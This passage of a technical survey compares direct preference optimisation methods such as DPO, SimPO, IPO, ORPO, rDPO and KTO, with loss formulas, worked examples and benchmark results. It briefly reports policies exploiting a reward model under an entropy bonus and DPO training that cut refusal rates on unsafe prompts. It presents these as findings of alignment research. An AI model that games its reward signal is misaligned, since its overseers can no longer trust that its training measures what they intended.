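The released model gained 28 points on the chat benchmark and lost 21 in mathematics. Halving the learning rate prevented nearly all of the loss in mathematics, but the resulting model scored 44.6% on the chat benchmark, below the 48.2% that DPO reached on the same data.

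DPO's reference model did not prevent forgetting either. In a separate test on GSM8K, where the starting model scored 68.7%, DPO reduced the score to 54.5% and SimPO to 55.7%. ORPO, which includes a fine-tuning term, scored 66.7%. Adding such a term to SimPO raised its score to 64.1% but cut its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Imitating the chosen responses seems to have protected mathematical ability better than DPO's comparison with a frozen model, but to have made chat quality considerably worse.

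The outcome also depends on the starting model. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4%, while DPO raised it to 67.8%. SimPO did not reduce math performance at any of the three learning rates tested. It moved Gemma from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which shows that users preferred the SimPO version to the original Gemma but not whether they preferred it to the DPO version.

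*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes SimPO as less robust than DPO because it lacks a reference, and cites the SimPO paper for this. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) provide independent evidence in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, where they trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 1e-6, which works for DPO, SimPO failed with every margin they tried. The log-probabilities of the responses collapsed, and larger margins made the collapse worse. SimPO worked well at 2e-7.

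### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

DPO has a derivation from reinforcement learning, while Meng and colleagues offered SimPO without one and listed the gap among its limitations. Liu, Liu and Cohan and later Çağatan and Akgün supplied part of it. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

maximise: average of r(x, y) + α · entropy(π)

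The best policy is now proportional to exp(r(x, y) / α), with no reference model in the formula. Solving for the reward gives α · log π(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, that term cancels within a pair, leaving a loss on the policy's own log-probabilities. For responses up to a fixed length, the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability.

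Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that the derivation produces neither length normalisation nor the margin, and they add both afterwards as practical modifications. The version the derivation justifies is close to the one that scored 11.9% on Mistral-Base, so the theory explains little of SimPO's success.

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty in online training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, which a reward model scored. With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 1e-6. With the entropy bonus, every model tested at that rate began to exploit the reward model. At 1e-7, the smallest model improved, but it did as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its fine-tuned starting point, even at a lower rate.

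Their explanation is that the KL penalty pulls the policy back because it grows as the policy drifts. The entropy bonus instead grows as the policy's own responses become less probable, so nothing pulls the policy back. They ran each configuration only once and on a single task, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six strengths of the bonus.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed data set and the margin replace some of what a reference model does. DPO's loss can be read as a reference-free loss with a different margin for each pair, equal to β times the reference model's log-probability gap. In the worked pair that gap is 17, so at β = 0.1 DPO's margin is 1.7. During DPO training on Pythia-1B, the average gap for each batch stayed within a narrow range, which Çağatan and Akgün consider consistent with a fixed margin. But batch averages hide differences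 between individual pairs, which a fixed margin cannot adapt to.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) restores the reference model that SimPO removed. Its variant, N-SimPO, adds a penalty that limits how far the combined length-normalised probability of the two responses moves from its value under the reference model. This addresses the case in which both responses lose probability together.

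## What did the other variants change, and how far are they one formula?

Most of the remaining variants each address one problem with DPO, mainly wrong labels, long answers, falling probability of the chosen response, preferences of unequal strength, or the reliance on pairs. The changes are usually small. Almost every pairwise variant applies one function to the difference between two scores, sometimes after subtracting a margin, and some add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Pointwise variants apply similar functions to one response at a time. Because the variants are built from so few components, several teams published the same or nearly the same loss within months of each other.

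### Wrong labels

*ROPO* (2024) points to studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether people or models had supplied them. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed a simple remedy in 2023, conservative DPO (cDPO). If L is the DPO loss for the recorded label, L′ the loss for the reversed label and ε the assumed share of reversed labels, then

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′

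Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that this loss is biased, because its average over random label errors differs from the DPO loss on correct labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts where cDPO adds:

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

On the worked pair, L is 0.554 and L′ is 0.854. With ε = 0.1, the rDPO loss is 0.517 if the label is right and 0.892 if it is reversed. The average of these two losses, weighted 90 to 10, is 0.554, the DPO loss for the correct label.

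cDPO lowers DPO's gradient weight on every pair by ε, while rDPO raises it by ε / (1 − 2ε). With ε and β both at 0.1, cDPO stops widening the gap at about 22 and narrows any larger gap, so it also prevents the runaway gap that motivated IPO. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below 0.125. If a pair appears only once in the data, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the gap grows, which makes the runaway gap worse. The rDPO paper's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the scores stay within a fixed range.

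Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from data in which they had reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. On Llama-2-7B, with Anthropic's dialogue data and ε = 0.1, rDPO improved the fine-tuned model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. cDPO did worse than plain DPO in both tests. The film-review test suits rDPO because the errors were random and their rate was known, whereas people probably make most of their mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In theory, rDPO with 40% of labels reversed needs about 25 times as much data as DPO with clean labels.

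*ROPO* appeared a month after rDPO. In July 2024, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO, which uses an extra parameter to change how much each pair counts.

### Long answers and strong preferences

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO greatly exaggerates a small bias in its data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. Their variant, R-DPO, charges the reward α for every token and then repeats the DPO derivation, which gives

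loss = −log σ( β · gap + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )

If the chosen response is longer, the length term already explains part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen response is shorter, as in the worked pair, the policy learns more. With α = 0.01, that pair's gradient weight rises from 0.43 to 0.48.

R-DPO brought answer lengths close to those of the fine-tuned model, with only small, statistically insignificant changes in GPT-4's quality ratings. Park and colleagues also report gains of nearly 20% in win rate on dialogue and 15% on summaries over DPO models that wrote equally short answers. Those DPO models had a β of 0.5, the highest tested, so a strong KL penalty kept their answers short and also limited what they learned.

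DPO with an offset (ODPO) came out a month before R-DPO and changes the loss in the same place. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, wanted DPO to separate two responses further when one is much better than the other:

loss = −log σ( β · gap − Δ ), where Δ = α · log(score of y_w − score of y_l)

The scores can come from human ratings or from a classifier. R-DPO is the case in which Δ equals α · (|y_l| − |y_w|).

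The logarithm makes ODPO behave differently from its description. When two scores differ by less than 1, the offset is negative, so the loss requires less separation than DPO. In the film-review experiment, scores ran from 0 to 2, and two reviews of the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5. With α = 1, a pair that differs by 0.1 starts training with a gradient weight of 0.09, compared with 0.5 under DPO. Much of ODPO's effect in this experiment probably came from giving near-ties less weight.

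With 5,000 pairs, ODPO produced all the models with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and KL divergence. The evidence from summaries is weaker. GPT-4 picked ODPO's summaries over DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures, with only 100 prompts at each.

### When the chosen response becomes less probable

DPO's loss can fall even while both the chosen and rejected responses lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. At least six papers had already reported it that year. The practical effect depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen one loses.

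A small invented case shows how it can go to the opposite answer. A model has to respond to a statement with one word, and the data prefer "No" to "Never". The model computes a logit for each word and converts the logits to probabilities. Suppose that one internal number represents how negative the answer should be, and that it enters the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" multiplied by 2, 1 and −1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower that number. Lowering it by 1 has this effect:

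| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability after | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The gap between the log-ratios of "No" and "Never" has grown from 0 to 1, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.644 at β = 0.1. Training is succeeding by that measure, but the most probable answer is now "Yes".

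Razin and colleagues proved that the same mechanism operates in real models, which represent each word by a vector of thousands of numbers. When a model trains on one pair of single-token responses, another token gains most if its vector points in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

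They tested this by training models with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to other ways of writing "yes", such as in lower case or after a space. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

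The damage was serious in a safety experiment. The team generated two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the models on these pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as with "No" and "Never".

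Proposed remedies change either the loss or the data. *Smaug* (2024) introduced DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · (gap − λ · max(0, −log-ratio of y_w)) )

The penalty is zero on the worked pair. If both log-probabilities fall by 10, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged, the DPOP loss with λ = 1 rises from 0.554 to 0.974. Smaug-72B, trained with DPOP, was the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, though that score also depends on the base model and the data.

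A more common remedy adds the fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, as SLiC-HF and RRHF had done in 2023. In the safety experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates without changing the loss, by removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations in the model. Their measure of similarity, the CHES score, adds up the vectors that the model computes at each token of a response, takes the inner product of the two responses' sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for response length, worked best.

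The two papers disagree about the cause. *Smaug* found that chosen responses lose probability especially when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict this loss on UltraFeedback, while their own score perfectly ranked groups of pairs by the size of the loss.

Raising the chosen response's probability is not enough either. In the same month, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a higher probability for the chosen response did not reliably improve output and could make it worse. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there.

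### Scoring each response separately

Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss such as KTO's changes when both responses' scores fall equally, which gives it some protection against displacement. Write z_w and z_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which are 0.2 and −0.1 in the worked pair. Three later methods use these losses:

| Method | Date | Loss | On the worked pair |
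|---|---|---|---|
| NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) | February 2024 | −log σ(z_w) − ½ log σ(−z_w) − ½ log σ(−z_l) | 1.319 |
| BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) | April 2024 | −log σ(z_w − δ) − log σ(δ − z_l) | 1.242 |
| APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization) | August 2024 | −σ(z_w) + σ(z_l) | −0.075 |

NCA's two terms in z_w have opposite effects and balance at z_w = 0.69, so the chosen response has a definite target above its starting point. BCO trains a classifier to tell good responses from bad ones and, like KTO, can use unpaired ratings. Its δ is the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad responses, here 0.05. APO-Zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely than under the reference model. APO-Down makes both less likely, for cases where the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones in the data.

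*Cal-DPO* (2024) combines the two approaches. It keeps a DPO-style term and adds two squared-error terms, which pull the chosen log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one towards −1/(2β). Cal-DPO therefore sets a target for each log-ratio, while IPO sets one only for the difference between them. On the worked pair at β = 0.1, the squared terms add up to 25, rising to 205 if both log-probabilities fall by 10.

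This protection did not make pointwise losses better overall. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematical reasoning in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026). The model trained with DPO solved an average of 32.8% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 31.0% for Cal-DPO and 30.8% each for NCA and APO-Zero.

### Preference training as classification

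In February 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and a relative of SLiC-HF differ only in one function. Their framework, GPO, treats preference learning as classification. The model predicts which of two responses people preferred, and it is right if the gap is positive. Accuracy does not work as a training loss because it does not change when the gap moves slightly. Statisticians have long replaced it with smoother functions, and each of these gives a preference loss when applied to x = β · gap.

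| Function | Known in statistics as | Preference method | x = 0.3 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−x)) | Logistic loss | DPO | 0.554 | 0.127 |
| (x − 1)² | Squared loss | IPO | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| max(0, 1 − x) | Hinge loss | SLiC type | 0.700 | 0 |
| e^(−x) | Exponential loss | None at the time | 0.741 | 0.135 |
| max(0, 1 − x)² | Truncated quadratic loss | None at the time | 0.490 | 0 |
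| 1 / (1 + e^x)² | Savage loss | None at the time | 0.181 | 0.014 |

Logistic regression uses the first function and support vector machines use the third. Tang and colleagues proved that DPO's main equivalence holds for all of these functions: minimising the loss gives the same policy as training a reward model with the same function and then solving the KL-penalised objective exactly.

The table needs two qualifications. SLiC-HF uses plain log-probabilities without a reference model and adds an imitation term, so GPO covers only a modified version of it. The paper also presents all six functions as convex, but the Savage loss is not. It flattens out for badly misranked pairs, which makes it robust to wrong labels.

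Near the start of training the functions are even more alike. For small gaps, a Taylor expansion gives

average loss ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · (average gap) + ½ · f″(0) · β² · (average squared gap)

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the second term rewards a larger gap, and the third term penalises gaps in either direction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) compares these terms to the reward and the KL penalty in RLHF. Every smooth loss therefore at first behaves like IPO, with a penalty strength set by |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss. The hinge loss has no such penalty near zero because it is a straight line there.

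This expansion also recovers the fourfold difference in units between DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues write IPO with a target gap of 1/β, where the original has 1/(2τ), so their β is twice τ. DPO at β = 0.4 matches their squared loss at β = 0.2, which is the original IPO at τ = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues and Winata and colleagues both write IPO as (β · gap − ½)², which has the same target as the original, so a setting copied from one paper to another can be wrong by a factor of two.

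Tang and colleagues showed that the true KL penalty has the same gradient as a squared penalty on responses that the policy generates itself. The offline losses penalize only responses in the data set, which limits the comparison with the KL penalty. If displacement moves probability from "No" to an answer that no pair contains, the offline penalty does not apply to the new answer.

In experiments on summarisation, the GPO losses produced similar trade-offs between quality and KL divergence, though they needed different values of β, as the theory predicts. Tang and colleagues concluded that choosing β well appeared to matter more than choosing the loss function. Six of IPO's seven inventors co-wrote the paper, so this conclusion is close to a concession. A year later, *C2-DPO* (2025) again set out a classification framework that includes DPO and IPO.

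### Changing the score

GPO varies the function applied to the log-ratio. The f-DPO family, from September 2023, keeps the logistic function and changes the score instead. It does this by replacing the KL penalty with another measure of the distance between the policy and the reference model. This distance is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference model, where u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Solving the objective as DPO does gives a reward of β · f′(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels within a pair, leaving β · f′(u) as the score.

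| Distance | Score, without β | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty used in RLHF | log u | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | log(2u / (1 + u)) | 0.57 | −0.62 | 1.19 |
| Forward KL (policy and reference swapped) | −1/u | −0.14 | −2.72 | 2.58 |

The chosen response's score can grow without limit only in the first row. With forward KL it can never exceed 0, so once the chosen response has gained some probability, nearly all further progress comes from suppressing the rejected one. In the worked pair, the push on the rejected response is already about 20 times as strong as the push on the chosen one. Forward KL also did poorly in tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, averaging 28.4% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with DPO's 32.8%.

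AlphaPO makes a similar change to SimPO. It scores a response as (β/α) · (1 − P^(−α)), where P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's score, β times the average log-probability. At α = 1, it equals −β divided by the odds that ORPO uses.

RainbowPO, presented at ICLR 2025, sorted the variants' changes to DPO into seven kinds: length normalisation, the link function, the margin, the reference model, a weight for each prompt, resampling of the training responses, and an added fine-tuning loss. Its own loss combines several of these and blends DPO's reference model with SimPO's fixed margin.

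Most of the pairwise methods therefore fit one line:

loss = F( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − m ) + λ · (fine-tuning loss on y_w)

| Method | Date | Score s | Function F | Margin m | Fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | Average log-probability | Hinge | None | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Total log-probability | Hinge | Fixed | Yes |
| DPO | May 2023 | Log-ratio | Logistic | None | No |
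| IPO | October 2023 | Log-ratio | Square | Fixed | No |
| CPO | January 2024 | Total log-probability | Logistic | None | Yes |
| ODPO | February 2024 | Log-ratio | Logistic | From quality scores | No |
| R-DPO | March 2024 | Log-ratio | Logistic | From lengths | No |
| ORPO | March 2024 | Log-odds | Logistic | None | Yes |
| SimPO | May 2024 | Average log-probability | Logistic | Fixed | No |

Here the hinge function is max(0, −v), where v is the quantity in brackets, and β is part of the score. On the worked pair, the ranking part of RRHF's loss is 0.25 because the rejected response has the higher average log-probability. SLiC-HF's margin term is 0 for any margin up to 20 because the chosen response leads by 20 in total log-probability. With β = 0.1, the contrastive part of CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) is 0.127.

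Some methods do not fit the shared formula. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes both R-DPO and DPOP as DPO with an added penalty, but only R-DPO's penalty is a fixed margin. DPOP's penalty depends on how the chosen response's probability changes during training, so the loss no longer depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. KTO, NCA, BCO and APO-Zero do not use that difference at all.

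### From ORPO to ASFT

In one case a short calculation connects the pairwise and pointwise families. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), published in September 2024, uses the same odds as ORPO but scores each response separately. Let p and q be the geometric mean token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Leaving out the fine-tuning loss that both methods add, the ASFT loss is

−log σ(log(p / (1 − p))) − log σ(−log(q / (1 − q)))

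The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so the first σ equals p and the second equals 1 − q. The loss is therefore −log p − log(1 − q), the ordinary loss for a classifier that should label the chosen response "yes" and the rejected one "no".

ORPO applies σ to the difference between the two log-odds. That gives the chosen response's odds as a share of the total:

σ(difference) = p(1 − q) / ( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) )

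Taking minus the logarithm gives

ORPO loss = −log p − log(1 − q) + log( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) )

The first two terms are the ASFT loss. On the worked pair, p is 0.223 and q is 0.287, so the ASFT loss is 1.838 and the last term is −0.963. They add up to ORPO's odds term, 0.875.

The last term can be explained with two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. ASFT maximises the chance that the first lands heads and the second tails, while ORPO maximises that chance given that exactly one lands heads. This is also the general difference between the families, since a pairwise loss assumes that one response won and models only which one.

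Gorbatovski and colleagues, who proved the identity, conclude that ORPO's loss never exceeds ASFT's when p and q add up to at most 1. Per-token averages can violate this condition, but it is unnecessary, because the expression inside the last logarithm is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

### Borrowed or reinvented?

Citations show that many of the overlaps were deliberate. RRHF ranked responses by average log-probability 13 months before SimPO, and CPO used the same logistic comparison as SimPO, also without a reference model, four months before it. Meng and colleagues cite both methods and tested them as baselines for SimPO. They combined the two approaches, added the margin, and removed the fine-tuning loss. CPO was itself derived from DPO by assuming a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Amini and colleagues cite SLiC-HF and RRHF, and explain that their own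 offset varies between pairs, whereas SLiC-HF's is fixed.

In March 2025, *RePO* kept SimPO's average log-probability and fixed margin but replaced the logistic function with a hinge. With the margin set to zero, this loss is the same as RRHF's ranking term from April 2023. *RePO* cites SLiC-HF, the other early hinge loss, and describes its margin.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues tested it in May 2024 to find out which part of SimPO mattered. In July, Ahrabian and colleagues proposed it as a separate method, LN-DPO, in a study that also included SimPO, so they knew where the idea came from.

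APO-Zero is a special case of KTO under a different name. If KTO's reference point is fixed at 0 and its two weights at 1, its losses for a pair add up to 1 − σ(z_w) + σ(z_l). This is APO-Zero's loss plus 1, and the added constant doesn't affect training. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already tested KTO with its reference point fixed at 0. The two methods came from overlapping teams, with Winnie Xu and Douwe Kiela working on both.

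Natarajan, one of rDPO's three authors, had already published the method's correction formula in 2013, for ordinary classifiers with noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues cite that work and point out that another team had used cDPO's loss, unchanged, to train reward models.

Other cases look like independent discovery. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* uses a squared error to train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between a reward model's scores for them. This is in effect IPO with a separate target for each pair. According to a footnote, "independent work" by Mao and colleagues and by others had recently explored a similar loss. Park and colleagues say that a multi-objective version of DPO from 2023 had a similar objective to R-DPO, and they cite a concurrent paper that corrected reward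 models for length in much the same way.

Some claims to be first were too broad. Park and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that they were studying the length problem in DPO "for the first time". Six months later, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also claimed to propose "for the first time" that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. The later paper adds a theoretical proof, but the sensitivity was already known.

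In the last ten days of May 2024, two papers reported that DPO-trained models often give the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one. This mismatch motivated the method in the SimPO paper, while *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The SimPO paper cites the rankings paper as concurrent work, so neither result came from the other. But Sadhika Malladi, who worked on the rankings paper, and Danqi Chen, who worked on SimPO, were both at Princeton and co-wrote *Unintentional Unalignment* five months later.

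Yang, Zhang and colleagues later formalised the same weakness in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which proves that DPO matches RLHF only if RLHF's best policy itself favours the responses that people preferred. That condition fails if the reference model favours a rejected response strongly enough. DPO then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, but not necessarily the more likely of the two.

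## Do the variants beat DPO when each is tuned with equal care?

On present evidence, the pairwise variants IPO, ORPO and SimPO perform about as well as well-tuned DPO, and the pointwise variants perform about as well or worse. Some results favour a variant by a few points, but most of these come from tests too small to show that the advantage is real.

The papers that introduced the variants cannot settle the question, because each used different base models, data, judges and settings. Their results also conflict, for example on whether KTO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Researchers often put less effort into baselines than into the new method, as the poor DPO baselines in the ORPO paper showed. A fair test has to start every method from the same model and tune the settings for each.

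### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech came closest to such a test in an ICML 2026 paper. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-Zero and ASFT), but left out KTO, the best-known pointwise method.

For the chat experiments, the team fine-tuned the base models Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 208,000 conversations from the UltraChat data set. They then trained the models with each method for one pass over the same 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In a separate experiment, they trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts.

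The team tried at least six values of β for each method, usually at four learning rates. ORPO and ASFT had no β in their original form, so the team added one that multiplies the log-odds. Tuning it raised the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On summaries, where ASFT would have looked useless at its original setting, tuning raised its win rate by 43 points.

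### Splitting ORPO into two stages

Before the main comparison, the team tested ORPO's claim that one training stage is enough. They used UltraFeedback for both fine-tuning and preference training, so the two-stage versions had no extra data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
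| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO with its fine-tuning term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO without that term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO's score rose from about 14% to 24% when Gorbatovski and colleagues added a separate fine-tuning stage and removed ORPO's own fine-tuning term. Adding the stage alone did not help. They had expected the term to be redundant, because ORPO's odds term already contains the fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The extra term shifts training toward imitation and away from telling the two responses apart.

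The one-stage runs fit this account. They did best when the odds term had a weight of λ = 1, the highest of the four values tested and ten times what Hong and colleagues used for Mistral. A higher weight might have narrowed the gap.

The version of ORPO that matches DPO is therefore quite different from the published method. It still needs no reference model, but it needs a separate fine-tuning stage, which ORPO was supposed to remove.

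### How the eight losses compared

The next table gives each method's best result on the Llama models. The summarization scores are win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 8B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
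| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. Their 8B results are slightly more favorable to the variants, since DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise methods on both benchmarks. ORPO leads it by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. SimPO leads it by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. They trained each setting only once, so these error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

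ORPO's first place on AlpacaEval 2 depends on a single good setting. Each method scores a little lower when averaged over its three best settings: 27.1% for IPO, 27.0% for SimPO, 26.2% for DPO and 25.7% for ORPO.

On Mistral-7B, IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score, at 24.5%, and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score, at 22.3%. IPO scored 15.9% on Arena-Hard, well below SimPO's confidence interval. This gap is the clearest sign in the chat experiments that pairwise losses can perform differently. However, SimPO had a wider hyperparameter search on Mistral, with seven values of its margin γ as well as eight of β.

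### How much tuning did DPO need?

The best β for DPO was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for the 3B chat model, 0.005 for Mistral and 0.003 for the 8B model. The last value is about a thirtieth of the default of 0.1.

This probably explains part of SimPO's original lead. In a very similar set-up, with Llama-3-8B and the same preference data, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points, but they did not try a β below 0.01 for DPO. When lower values were included, the lead on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.8 points. However, tests by Liu, Liu and Cohan showed that a very low β is not a safe default.

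T-Tech searched more settings for some methods than for others. On the 8B model, it tried 18 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO but only seven for SimPO, all at one learning rate. It also used the same benchmark to pick each method's best settings and to report its score, which favours methods with more attempts. The pointwise losses had 24 to 36 attempts each and still came last, so uneven tuning does not explain their lower scores.

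DPO and IPO did best on the 8B model at the highest learning rate tested, and six of the eight methods did best on Mistral at the lowest. In these cases, a learning rate outside the tested range may work even better.

The amount of fine-tuning the starting model had received also mattered. The team repeated the 8B experiment after fine-tuning on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat. With about 10% of the conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of them. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others, and at 3% ORPO and SimPO fell behind ASFT. A frozen reference model seems to help most when the starting model has had little fine-tuning.

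### Why did pairwise losses do better?

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, on both the 8B model and Mistral. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the pairwise-pointwise division gave the largest difference on all four scores examined for the 8B model, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. On the 3B model, the difference was small on AlpacaEval 2 and absent on MT-Bench. On summaries, nearly every method won more than 90% of the time.

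Methods differ in more than one respect, so a better test keeps the score of a response fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. The experiments on mathematics with Qwen2.5 contain three such comparisons. One is between ORPO and ASFT, which both use log-odds. For the other two, the team built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two scores, AlphaPO's and the forward KL score from f-DPO. The table shows the average share of problems solved across six benchmarks, where a program checks the answers.

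| Score | 7B, pairwise (%) | 7B, pointwise (%) | 14B, pairwise (%) | 14B, pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. This supports the team's main finding that differences in quality come mainly from the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses, and only secondarily from the choice of score. In the table, that holds when the choice of score is between log-ratios and log-odds. With forward KL, however, even the pairwise loss did worse than every pointwise loss built on another score, so a poor score can lower quality more than a pointwise loss does.

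SimPO also scored lower than DPO in mathematics, with 31.5% against 32.8% on the 14B model, although the team gave it the wider hyperparameter search. Its best β there was 20, the highest value tested.

The team's proposed explanation involves prompt bias, its term for the average score of all the responses to one prompt. A pairwise loss doesn't directly push this average up or down. On the worked pair, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same strength, 0.43, so the two pushes cancel. ASFT's pushes are 0.78 up and 0.29 down, which leaves a net push to raise both scores together. According to the team, a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to adjust these averages, which leaves less for ranking difficult pairs.

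If this explanation is right, the tradeoff should be visible only on tasks of medium difficulty. The model has capacity for both jobs when the task is very easy, and can do neither well when it is very hard.

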